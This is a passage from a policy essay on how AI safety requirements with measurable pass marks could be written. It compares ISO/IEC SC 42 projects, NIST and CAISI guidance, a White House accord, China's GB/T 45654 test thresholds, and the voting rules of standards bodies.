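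The ISO/IEC 24029 series is closer to product testing. It concerns the robustness of neural networks, the type of AI system behind most modern products. Part 1 is a Technical Report that gives background on existing assessment methods. Part 2 is a full International Standard on formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of sampling. A typical proof shows that a small change to the input cannot change the system's answer:

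f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is an input such as an X-ray image, x′ is an altered version of it, f is the system's answer, and ε (epsilon) is the largest alteration the proof covers. The proof applies to every alteration up to that size, whereas a test covers only the alterations someone tried.

The strength of the guarantee then depends on ε. Suppose each pixel in an X-ray has a brightness from 0 to 255. One company proves that its fracture detector gives the same answer when every pixel changes by up to 1 step, which a doctor would not notice. Another proves the same for up to 10 steps. Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, so both companies could follow it and present a valid proof. A hospital that asks only for "an assessment under ISO/IEC 24029-2" could get either product.

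A regulator can supply the missing numbers. For example:

> An independent tester shall draw 1,000 X-ray images at random from those taken in the past year at the hospitals that will use the system. For at least 990 of them, the provider shall prove, using a method selected and applied under ISO/IEC 24029-2, that no change of up to 5 brightness steps per pixel alters the system's answer.

This clause would also need a limit on wrong answers, because a detector that reports "no fracture" for every image is perfectly robust. The numbers are invented, but it is realistic for the international committee to supply a method that laboratories in different countries can share and for the regulator to decide how good the result has to be. Part 3 of the series, on statistical methods, had completed its enquiry vote by June 2026 and could provide a shared method for tests based on samples.

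### Functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with systems people rely on to prevent accidents, such as the reactor shutdown system in the previous section. SC 42's one publication on the subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469. It distinguishes three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet, which a factory robot can illustrate:

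- **AI performs the safety function.** A neural network watches for people and stops the robot when someone comes too close.
- **Conventional technology keeps the AI safe.** A neural network steers the robot, but an ordinary light barrier cuts the power when someone crosses it.
- **AI helps to build the safety function.** An engineer uses AI to write the software for the light barrier.

The second arrangement is the easiest to regulate. Engineers have failure data for light barriers, so a standard can require that a barrier fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, however unpredictable the neural network is. In the first arrangement, the neural network itself has to meet that target, and no comparable failure data exist for it. An AI safety clause can sometimes avoid this problem by applying the numerical limit to a conventional device next to the AI.

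TR 5469 describes the properties, risk factors and methods for all three cases, but as a Technical Report it can't require any of them. SC 42 is now developing a three-part Technical Specification on the same subject, TS 22440, with the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, the standard with the four safety integrity levels. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to DIN, Part 1 will set requirements on matters such as risk factors, methods and architectures, for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI says it will apply to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning.

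TS 22440 is the most promising of SC 42's projects for someone who wants a strict limit. If the final text works as planned, IEC 61508 or a similar standard would provide the numerical target, and TS 22440 would explain what an engineer must do when part of the system is AI. It would only help with systems that perform or need a safety function in this engineering sense, such as robots and industrial plant, and would not normally cover a hiring tool or a chatbot.

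Progress has been slow. SC 42 approved the project for TR 5469 in April 2020 and published the report in January 2024. It agreed to put the proposal for requirements to a vote in April 2023. Three years later the text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft, with comments closing on 11 April 2026.

### The case for starting with vocabulary and management

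SC 42's defenders would say this record makes sense because general standards should come before industry-specific ones. Diab's slide presentation *AI Overview ISO SC42* describes the committee's documents as "horizontal", meaning they apply across industries. Other committees then build on them to write standards for health care, finance or manufacturing. On this view, nobody should expect a horizontal committee to set the error rate for a fracture detector, because its members don't know enough about fractures.

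Shared definitions have some value, because a requirement about "the model" or "the operator" will cause disputes if the drafters mean different things by those words. Later SC 42 texts reuse definitions from earlier ones. ISO/IEC 42001 depends on the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989, and the draft standard on logging takes its definition of "controller" from an earlier document on keeping AI systems under control.

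SC 42 never intended ISO/IEC 42001 to be a product safety rule. The standard's stated purpose is to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". The committee approved the project in October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission's finding is a good reason not to use the standard for Article 17, but weak evidence that SC 42 did its job badly.

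Committees for particular industries can also write firmer rules. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles (ISO, 2024), contains a clause headed "Requirements for conformity". It comes from outside SC 42 and draws on ISO 26262, the car industry's existing functional safety standard. That suggests an established safety regime for the product may matter more than AI vocabulary. Makers of hiring tools and chatbots have no equivalent of ISO 26262.

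The argument that management and terminology were a first stage was stronger in 2022, when SC 42 had just published its vocabulary. If it were right, requirements should by now be a growing share of the work. SC 42's own projects for individual industries show little sign of this. They include healthcare terminology, a Technical Report on AI in health informatics, and another on what standards the financial sector needs.

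### What is in the pipeline

In the rest of the work programme, three drafts have "requirements" in their titles: a specification on measuring uncertainty, a standard on how organisations combine people and machines in teams, and Part 1 of TS 22440. The titles of another ten offer guidance and don't mention requirements. The table shows the stage that the drafts most relevant to safety had reached by June 2026.

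| Subject | Draft | Stage in June 2026 | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Requirements and guidance |
| Human oversight | ISO/IEC 42105 | Final draft | Guidance |
| Verification and validation | TS 42119-3 | Final draft, second version | Analysis of AI systems |
| Statistical robustness tests | ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Enquiry vote closed | A method |
| Functional safety | TS 22440-1 | Committee draft, comments closed | Requirements |
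| Generative AI risks | TS 25568 | Committee draft | Guidance |
| Incident reporting | ISO/IEC 25870 | Just started | Data elements for reports |
| Red teaming | TS 42119-7 | Just started | Part of the series on testing |

Logging is the best test of whether SC 42 can agree on requirements for the product itself. A log is a system's record of its own operation, and investigators need it to find out why something went wrong. SC 42 is developing a logging standard in parallel with CEN. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that this standard had reached the final draft stage and a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, with neither finished.

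The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to enquiry in November 2025 does place duties on the system. Logging functions "shall enable the recording of events" that help to identify risky situations, but the company's own risk management process determines which situations those are. The company must also select the events it logs on the basis of risk, and log the inputs and outputs relevant to detecting those events at a frequency that is technically feasible and allows it to manage the risk. The draft mentions Europe's prEN 18228 and ISO/IEC 23894 as examples of risk management standards a company could use.

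Suppose an AI system that schedules hospital operations postpones an urgent one, and the patient dies. Investigators want to see every change the system made to the schedule that week. If the hospital's supplier had identified postponements as a risk, the draft would require the system to record them. Investigators most need a log to uncover risks the supplier overlooked, but if it had overlooked this one, the log might contain nothing useful, and the supplier could argue that it had followed the standard.

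The draft has two partial remedies. The supplier has to explain and justify its criteria for choosing events in the technical documentation, so an investigator can at least attack the reasoning. A separate clause also lists information that a log must contain. On the other hand, the draft says that entries "should be timestamped", which is only a recommendation. A simple minimum would improve the clause a great deal:

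> Whatever the outcome of the risk assessment, the system shall record every decision that changes a patient's appointment, with the time, the input and the identity of any person who approved it.

Only a standard for hospital scheduling could include that sentence unchanged. A horizontal standard could still require every system to record its outputs and any human intervention, unless the company justifies an exception.

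ISO/IEC's draft *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* is relevant to BSI's invented clause about stopping a system within two seconds. It covers how people monitor and control AI, and it extends TS 8200, a 2024 specification on controllability that deals with matters such as how control passes from a machine to a person and what resources the transfer uses. A drafter could borrow useful concepts from both, but a guidance document is the wrong place for a compulsory two-second limit.

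The incident reporting project is at a much earlier stage. Its title refers to "data elements", the items of information in a report, such as what happened and which system was involved. Common data elements would let regulators in different countries compare incidents. Any obligation to file a report would have to come from a law or a contract.

Generative AI shows how far the committee is behind the technology. Chatbots became popular in late 2022, yet by June 2026 SC 42 had not published the amendments that add generative AI to its vocabulary and its framework for machine learning, though both had completed their enquiry votes. The document on generative AI risks was a committee draft and will contain guidance. If vocabulary has to come first, binding rules for a new technology will take even longer.

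### AI agents and frontier models

No title in SC 42's June 2026 catalogue mentions AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, or frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Schlenoff (2026) said in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* that "no consensus standards yet exist for agents". He heads the AI standards division at NIST, the American government's measurement institute. He also called governance approaches designed for earlier, predictive AI "brittle" when applied to agents. A person usually reads a predictive system's output and decides what to do, whereas an agent acts on its own output.

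NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST plans to help industry write standards, support shared protocols that let agents work together, and fund research on security and on how agents prove their identity. A concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation drew more than 600 emails. This work is worthwhile, but identifying which agent made a payment is different from limiting how much it may spend.

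Some of SC 42's general documents already apply to agents and frontier models. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company whose agent makes payments for customers could obtain a certificate today. The company would have to assess the risks and set its own criteria, but the standard would not require a spending limit or a working stop button. Tests for the underlying models could eventually come from the drafts on the quality of text generators and on red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. A draft framework for describing AI systems' capabilities had reached the enquiry stage, and regulators might use it to define which models a rule covers.

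The logging draft comes closest to addressing how agents work. It mentions decisions that one AI system hands to another, which an investigator would need on record to trace a mistake through several agents. But it says only that logging "can involve" collecting such data, so a developer can omit it without breaching that clause.

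## Deciding which body should write the requirement

SC 42's catalogue has little to copy for an AI clause with a pass mark, so national texts are the next place to look. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, have chosen opposite approaches. American federal texts are advisory and let companies set the limits. China has published a standard with sample sizes and pass rates, though part of what it measures is political.

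### American guidance

The main American text is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For each, it lists outcomes a company should aim for, such as showing that a system is safe before deployment. It does not set the level of risk a company may tolerate, and nobody has to use it. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide presentation, calls the framework "detailed voluntary guidance" and notes that agency guidelines are not standards in ISO's sense.

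The framework still has influence. Some standards refer to it, and NIST has published "crosswalks" that match its parts to those of other frameworks. The government can also rewrite it without a committee vote. In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, the US federal government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This process lets a country fix a bad clause quickly, but it gives good clauses little protection from a new administration that wants to delete them.

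NIST's testing centre has changed too. The US AI Safety Institute began work at NIST in early 2024 to evaluate advanced models and write guidance on them. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The centre still tests models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model can do.

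That access depends on voluntary agreements, and CAISI cannot block a release, but its expertise could still improve standards. In November 2026 the centre, by then called CAISSI, asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Before a committee could limit how much a model helps an amateur make a weapon, it would need a reliable way to measure that help.

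A second federal testing scheme offers standards writers much less. President Trump ordered the framework in June 2026, Newsday reported. It provides for vetting the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, and participation is again voluntary. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, and Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that CAISI had no role in the order. The government kept the framework private. Fortune (2026) found in August that companies releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, were unsure whether they could submit them. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, joined a coalition letter asking the administration to publish the framework. The reviews may well catch dangerous flaws, but while the framework is private, other countries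 cannot copy its tests and outsiders cannot show that a company failed them.

### Zero drafts and agent standards

NIST also tries to influence standards before a committee starts work on them. In July 2026 it released its first "zero draft", a preliminary text that it will later propose to a standards body. NIST hopes this method will be faster than starting from scratch and will involve people who don't normally sit on committees. Anyone could comment by email until 16 September, so a safety researcher with no seat on a national committee could suggest a clause, although the standards body that takes up the draft may remove it.

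NIST's "zero draft" covers public documentation of AI models and datasets. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes templates that would make these documents consistent, which would help with companies publishing figures that nobody can compare. However, the scope refers to fields that "should or could be included", so a company could presumably leave a field blank if the answer would embarrass it.

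NIST's other planned zero draft, on testing, will offer a general framework built on "organization-defined requirements and objectives" and will not focus on particular methods. If a standards body adopts it in that form, companies will share a vocabulary for tests but still choose their own pass marks.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) takes the same approach, describing "voluntary guidelines" that will inform industry-led standards. NIST warned of "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" in its launch announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The agency was mainly worried that agents and the systems they use wouldn't work together or earn people's trust.

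NIST has a respectable reason for holding back. Its slides classify terminology and testing methods as urgent and ready for standardisation, test datasets and conformity assessment as needing more scientific work, and explaining how models reach decisions as needing much more. A pass mark set before anyone can measure the hazard properly could be useless or reward the wrong behaviour. But companies release models in the meantime, which weakens this argument. A market-driven system also tends to produce the standards that companies need to sell their products, and few customers will pay extra for a product that is safer for other people.

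### State laws that borrow from standards

Several American states have attached legal consequences to these texts. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, gives a defence to a company that discovers and corrects a violation and otherwise complies with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Texas offers a similar defence to a company that finds a violation through its own review and substantially complies with NIST's companion guide on generative AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and include in it an explanation of how they incorporate national and international standards.

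The Colorado and Texas laws reward compliance with documents that contain no pass marks. Suppose a Texan company finds in an internal review that its chatbot has broken the law. To use the defence, it would have to convince a court that it "substantially" followed a long list of suggestions. The more of those suggestions leave the decision to the company, the easier it will be to convince the court.

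California's law requires more because a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, though the developer still chooses what to promise in it. This resembles the process duty in which a company states its limit in advance and outsiders can hold the company to it.

State laws may also be short-lived. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described federal orders to identify "onerous" state AI laws and to consider a national reporting and transparency standard that would override conflicting state laws. The 2025 action plan was milder and accepted that states may pass "prudent laws". Anyone who puts a strict requirement in state law has to allow for a federal challenge.

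### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained, the two-page accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

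1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the White House agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

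These "minimum internal standards" are company policies, not standards in ISO's sense. They don't pass the test for a safety requirement either. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. It addresses the organisation, and it lets a company set a minimum that its models already meet. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but can check the auditor's findings only if the company publishes them.

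The accord could still lead to stricter rules. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If all six published their internal standards, a legislator could compare them and make the strictest practical limit compulsory, but legislators will have gained very little if the standards stay private.

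### China's pass marks

China distinguishes mandatory national standards, prefixed GB, from recommended ones, prefixed GB/T. Its standard on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory and has been in force since September 2025. It requires labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in a file's metadata. The text of a visible label on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, and a label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds.

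The labelling standard passes the earlier five-question test. It is mandatory, it applies to the product, it sets the limit itself, and anyone can show a breach with a ruler and a stopwatch. It grew out of a voluntary practice guide that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in 2023, and became binding about two years later. But it addresses a fairly narrow harm. A label warns viewers that a video of a politician is fake, but it doesn't affect what the model will help someone do.

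China's security requirements for generative AI services are more ambitious. TC260 published its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in February 2024, after a draft in October 2023. The national standard, GB/T 45654 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), followed in April 2025 and took effect in November. It came about 18 months after the first draft, half the time SC 42 allows a project to reach its final ballot.

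GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, but a company that ignored it would risk trouble with the regulator. It supports the registration that services able to shape public opinion need before they open to the public in China. The table shows the standard's main numbers.

| What the company or assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample of unspecified size | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
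| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
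| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The main text sets the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% limit on answers, and uses "shall" for both. The other pass marks and the sample sizes come from an appendix labelled "for reference", so a company could argue for a different method.

The emergency call system could pass a test by ranking every call as urgent, and a chatbot could likewise avoid bad answers by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. The last two rows of the table guard against this. The second set of questions covers China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't simply decline to discuss politics.

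### How strict the numbers are

A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to enforce the 90% limit. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing one such test, while a model that does so 92% of the time has about a 99% chance.

The limit is loose, because one answer in ten can be unacceptable. Ordinary users should see a lower rate, since the test questions are chosen to provoke bad answers. But the limit also applies to all hazards together rather than to each one separately. The standard lists 31 risks and asks for a bank of at least 2,000 questions, of which only 20 have to concern content that endangers someone's physical or mental health. If a company includes the minimum, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of those questions. A chatbot could give a dangerous answer to all ten and still score 99% if its other answers were acceptable.

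The company can also write the questions itself. The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model during training, and does not require the company to keep those questions out of the final assessment, so a model could be assessed on questions it was trained on. The requirement to update the bank at least monthly helps a little, but an independent bank and a separate limit for each hazard would help much more.

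CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote in its introduction to the English translation of the standard that it is unclear whether China can enforce the tougher measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The standard requires a company to have a mechanism for repeating its safety assessment after important updates, but lets the company do the assessment in-house.

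### Separating safety from political control

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine discrimination, five commercial violations, seven the rights of other people, and two the accuracy and reliability of services in areas such as medicine and finance.

The first group mixes political control with rules found in many countries. Incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and incitement of separatism are political offences, and a model's accurate criticism of the government could fall under them. The group also covers the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, which democracies restrict too. "False and harmful information" could mean either a fake cancer cure or a news report that is inconvenient for the government.

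Political risks also get more questions in the test, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups compared with 20 for each of the rest. The list does not mention help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model that resists human control, although an assessor might fit some of these under national security.

A democratic government could copy the structure and replace the list. The useful parts are the minimum number of questions for each hazard, the random sample, the pass mark and the matching test for excessive refusals. It should not copy the 90% figure for grave hazards, because a model that gives working instructions for a nerve agent once in every ten requests is dangerous even if it refuses the other nine.

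The standard includes numerical thresholds even though companies helped draft it. The drafting organisations included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Numbers may have been hard to avoid because the regulator needed something it could use for registration. Or the companies may have accepted 90% because their models could already reach it. The drafters do not explain in the text how they chose the figure.

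American policy also has a political side. The 2025 action plan said the federal government should buy large language models only from developers who ensure that the models are free from "top-down ideological bias". It also directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. These measures apply to government purchases and research, so they are much narrower than China's controls on public services, but they show how easily a national text about trustworthy AI can take on the politics of the government that commissioned it.

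### One obligation in five texts

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose chatbot that gives unacceptable answers to 12% of a broad set of test questions. Most people would agree that the company should have to test before release, but the texts differ on what happens after a result like this.

The AI RMF advises the company to show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. If the company has decided to tolerate 15%, it can release the chatbot and still say it follows the framework.

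If the company signed the White House accord, its internal controls should monitor the model, and an outside auditor should assess whether those controls work. The auditor could object if the company had set itself a limit of 10%, but not if it had set the limit at 15%.

SC 42's standard ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls under which a company defines how it will verify its system and makes sure appropriate requirements are met before deployment. As with the standard's other controls, the company sets the criteria and can leave a control out if it justifies doing so. SC 42's testing specification, TS 42119-2, would help the company choose suitable techniques but would not make 12% a failing result.

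The British government's voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, says developers shall test models and systems as part of a security assessment before releasing them, but it doesn't set a pass mark. ETSI turned the code into a Technical Specification within a few months and later into a European Standard.

Under the Chinese standard, the chatbot fails because only 88% of its answers are acceptable.

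| Text | Must the company test? | Who sets the pass mark? | Can it release the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI RMF | No | The company | Yes |
| White House accord | It has pledged to, with no legal duty | The company | Yes, if its own limit allows |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, unless it justifies omitting the control | The company | Yes, if its own criteria allow |
| British code and ETSI standard | Yes, for security | Nobody | Yes |
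| China's GB/T 45654 | Yes | The standard | Not if it wants to conform |

If the company reduced the unacceptable answers to 8%, the chatbot could pass in China too, even if most of the remaining failures were dangerous medical advice. None of the five texts has a separate limit for the worst answers. A legislator who wants one will have to write it and decide where to put it.

### The case for an international standard

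Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, made the best-known case for setting AI standards internationally. He argued that AI raises problems no country can solve alone, and that bodies such as ISO already know how to get experts to agree and to spread the resulting standards worldwide. Governments, customers and trade rules can then enforce standards that are officially voluntary. Shared standards might also help rival developers trust each other, because each could see that the others were taking the same precautions and would feel less pressure to skip them.

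His evidence was that the international bodies had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, led companies to spend heavily on environmental improvements, and written safety standards for industries such as nuclear energy and autonomous vehicles.

The cybersecurity and environmental successes came largely from ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 14001, which are management-system standards. Like ISO/IEC 42001, they let each company set its own targets. The nuclear and vehicle standards are firmer, but they belong to industries with a long history of product safety rules. ISO/IEC 42001 may match the success of the two earlier management-system standards, with thousands of certificates in dozens of countries, without requiring any company to meet a common limit.

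*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) cites Cihon's early observation that international standards work on AI had concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns. Cihon wanted developers who cared about safety to join the committees and change their direction. SC 42's output since then suggests that too few joined, or that joining was not enough.

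Businesses have a simpler argument for international standards, which is that they reduce compliance costs. The International Chamber of Commerce warned in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that countries' AI laws and standards are diverging, and recommended international, market-driven standards to connect them. A start-up that has to prepare different evidence for the EU, China and Texas may enter only one of those markets. Large companies can afford the lawyers, so fragmentation can protect them from competition. Cost is a real objection to having many standards, but a single standard could reduce it whether it was strict or lax.

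### The case for national experiments

A country can set a standard faster alone because it doesn't have to persuade dozens of others. China's standard for generative AI took effect in November 2025, before SC 42 had finished even its guidance on the subject.

National experiments also produce evidence. Nobody knows in advance whether a limit of 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 is achievable, or whether companies would meet it by making their chatbots useless. If one country tries it and publishes the results, other countries can learn from them. If SC 42 adopted the same limit worldwide and it proved badly chosen, correcting it would take another round of ballots. China's test method is public, but to learn from China's experience, a foreign regulator would also need to know how many services failed and whether harm declined.

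An ambitious country can also influence products beyond its borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. Companies that must meet strict EU rules often apply them everywhere because separate versions would cost more, and the EU's market is large enough that few companies want to leave it. California has had a similar influence on American car emissions.

Whether this works for AI depends on how easily a company can confine the change to one country. Training a separate model for each market is expensive, so a requirement that affects training, such as removing dangerous biology papers from the data, could benefit users everywhere. But companies can cheaply switch on a filter or a label for users in one country, so China's labelling rules and its list of banned political topics can stay in China, and a British limit enforced with an output filter would probably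 protect only people in Britain.

A country with strict requirements may also get the product late or not at all. The risk is greater for a small country because a developer loses little by leaving. A small country would do better to adopt a larger market's requirement or agree on a common limit with its neighbours.

### When divergence does harm

A company can usually meet two standards that differ only in strictness. If one country requires a failure rate below 1 in 100 and another requires one below 1 in 1,000, a company that meets the stricter limit has met both. Complying is harder when countries measure different things. Suppose five countries define a dangerous answer differently, and each requires its own test of 2,995 questions. The company then has to run nearly 15,000 questions, and it may not be able to use one country's results in another.

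With a shared method, the countries could use the same test and still set different limits. As with the emergency calls, a model would need to answer 2,995 random questions with no dangerous answers to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. On the same questions, it could give up to 20 dangerous answers and still show a rate below 1 in 100 at the same confidence, so one country could require zero while another accepted 20. Some local testing would still be necessary, because a model that behaves well in English may behave badly in Korean.

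The hardest conflicts arise when one country requires what another rejects. The Chinese standard expects a model to refuse questions that obviously invite subversive content, while American buyers are supposed to avoid models with a top-down ideological bias. One version of a model could hardly satisfy both. Technical harmonisation will not settle that disagreement, and a safety clause is more likely to succeed if its drafters keep it in a separate document from rules on political content.

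Fragmentation does the most harm when national standards differ in their definitions and test methods, and the least when they differ in their limits. A regulator gains nothing from having its own definition of a "dangerous answer", but it may have good reasons to allow fewer such answers than other regulators do.

### Attempts at coordination

The organisations that write international standards have tried to reduce the overlap. In December 2025, ISO, IEC and the UN's International Telecommunication Union held an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul. In a joint statement, they promised to consider AI's effects on society alongside technical questions, pay more attention to human rights, include a wider range of participants and help countries build expertise. These commitments could change who takes part in committees and what they discuss, but they set no limits for AI systems and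 don't oblige governments to align their national standards.

More practical coordination happens inside the projects. NIST's slides list contributions to more than a dozen international AI projects, mostly in SC 42, including editing the incident reporting standard and working on two parts of the testing series about red teaming. If American evaluators and SC 42 use the same methods, a result from one country will mean more in another. NIST also uses the slides to encourage Americans to "form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work". A delegation can use that advice to oppose a demanding test as well as a badly designed one.

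The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* calls for American diplomats to promote international approaches that encourage innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. China counts the international standards it has led as a national achievement. Delegates with such instructions may find it easier to agree on vocabulary than on a limit that would hurt one side's companies.

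*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that government testing institutes lead the work on frontier models, since they have technical staff and can speak for their countries. It considers three possible groups, which are the countries that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in May 2024, those countries plus China, and the whole world. A smaller group could agree on stricter tests but would cover fewer developers. The American institute has since become CAISI, which serves as the industry's contact point, and the proposal's prospects now depend partly on whether CAISI will support demanding tests.

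### Dividing the requirement between bodies

A drafter does not have to give the whole requirement to one body. For the chatbot, SC 42 could publish the method:

> For each listed hazard, an independent tester shall put 2,995 questions to the model, drawn at random from a bank that the provider has not seen. The tester shall report the number of dangerous answers separately for each hazard.

A national law could then supply the limit and the consequence:

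> A provider shall not release a model that gives a dangerous answer to any of the 2,995 questions on chemical weapons.

The method contains two "shall" clauses and no limit on the product, so a delegate from a country with light regulation can vote for it without committing its companies to a result. The law is short and leaves the statistics to specialists. Legislators can also tighten the limit later without reopening the international text. They would need a matching limit on excessive refusals, as in the Chinese standard, and would have to comply with trade law's restrictions on national product rules.

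This division works less well when the limit is built into the method. Testing BSI's two-second halt command takes only a stopwatch, and nearly all the disagreement is about the time limit. The drafter may as well start there with a national standard or regulation, or with an industry committee that already sets stopping times for similar machines.

SC 42 also takes time to agree on a method. A government that can't wait can publish both parts itself, keep them in separate annexes and offer the method to an international committee afterwards. Britain's cybersecurity code took a similar route to become a European Standard. If the committee weakens the method, the national version can remain in force while the argument continues, unless the country has promised to withdraw it.

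## Getting the requirement through the drafting committee

Anyone who proposes a clause to a standards committee has to persuade both the experts who edit the wording and the national standards bodies that vote on the finished document. If BSI took its two-second halt clause to SC 42, the working group could remove it without any country voting against it. The working group could also keep the clause, and the national bodies could then reject the whole document.

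### The votes an ISO/IEC standard needs

Under ISO/IEC rules, a draft has to pass two tests at the enquiry, and again at the final ballot if there is one. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members, the countries that participate in the committee, must be in favour. No more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those from countries outside the committee, may be negative. Neither test counts abstentions or negative votes without technical comments.

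Suppose 40 P-members vote, no other country does, and the result is 27 to 13:

- Votes in favour: 27 ÷ 40 = 67.5%, which passes the two-thirds test.
- Votes against: 13 ÷ 40 = 32.5%, which breaks the one-quarter limit.

The draft fails because 11 of the 40 votes are negative, one more than the one-quarter limit allows. When only P-members vote, the two-thirds test makes no difference, because any draft within the one-quarter limit already has at least 75% support.

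If 12 countries from outside the committee also voted yes, the 13 negative votes would be exactly a quarter of the 52 votes, and the draft would pass. A sponsor slightly short of support could therefore seek votes from countries that don't take part in the committee, though few of them will have studied the draft. Abstentions can help the opponents. If 12 of the 40 P-members abstain, only 28 votes count, and eight negative votes are enough to block the draft.

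If a draft fails the enquiry, the committee can revise it and hold an eight-week vote, return it to the comment stage, turn it into a Technical Specification or cancel it. Opponents of a single clause can therefore get it changed by threatening to block the draft. However, a national body may not make a yes vote conditional on a change, so it has to vote no or hope that the committee accepts its comments.

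### Europe's thresholds

European votes take account of a country's size. Under the CEN-CENELEC (2026) regulations, CEN approves a European Standard if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71% of the weighted votes.

If only the 27 EU countries voted under CEN's thresholds, Germany, France and Italy could together block a text that the other 24 supported, because they have nearly half of the EU's population. The 13 least populous countries could also block a text, despite having less than a tenth of the population, because the other 14 would have only 52% of the votes, which is too few to pass it. In SC 42, Germany's and Luxembourg's votes count equally.

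For standards that the Commission has requested, including those for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, first for all members and then for only the "Blue-type" members, which include the standards bodies of EU countries. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* explains that this system was needed to comply with a 2022 amendment to EU law. If the Blue-type members approve a standard, it passes even if the full membership rejects it. If they reject a standard that the full membership approves, the result is "pending". The drafting committee then discusses the result and advises the technical boards above it. If the boards can't reach consensus, the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote. Support from Blue-type members therefore matters most for getting a strict clause into an AI Act standard.

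### Whose preference the text matches

Committees usually don't write for their least demanding member, despite the common complaint that they do. A simple model, using numbers invented for illustration, shows why they don't.

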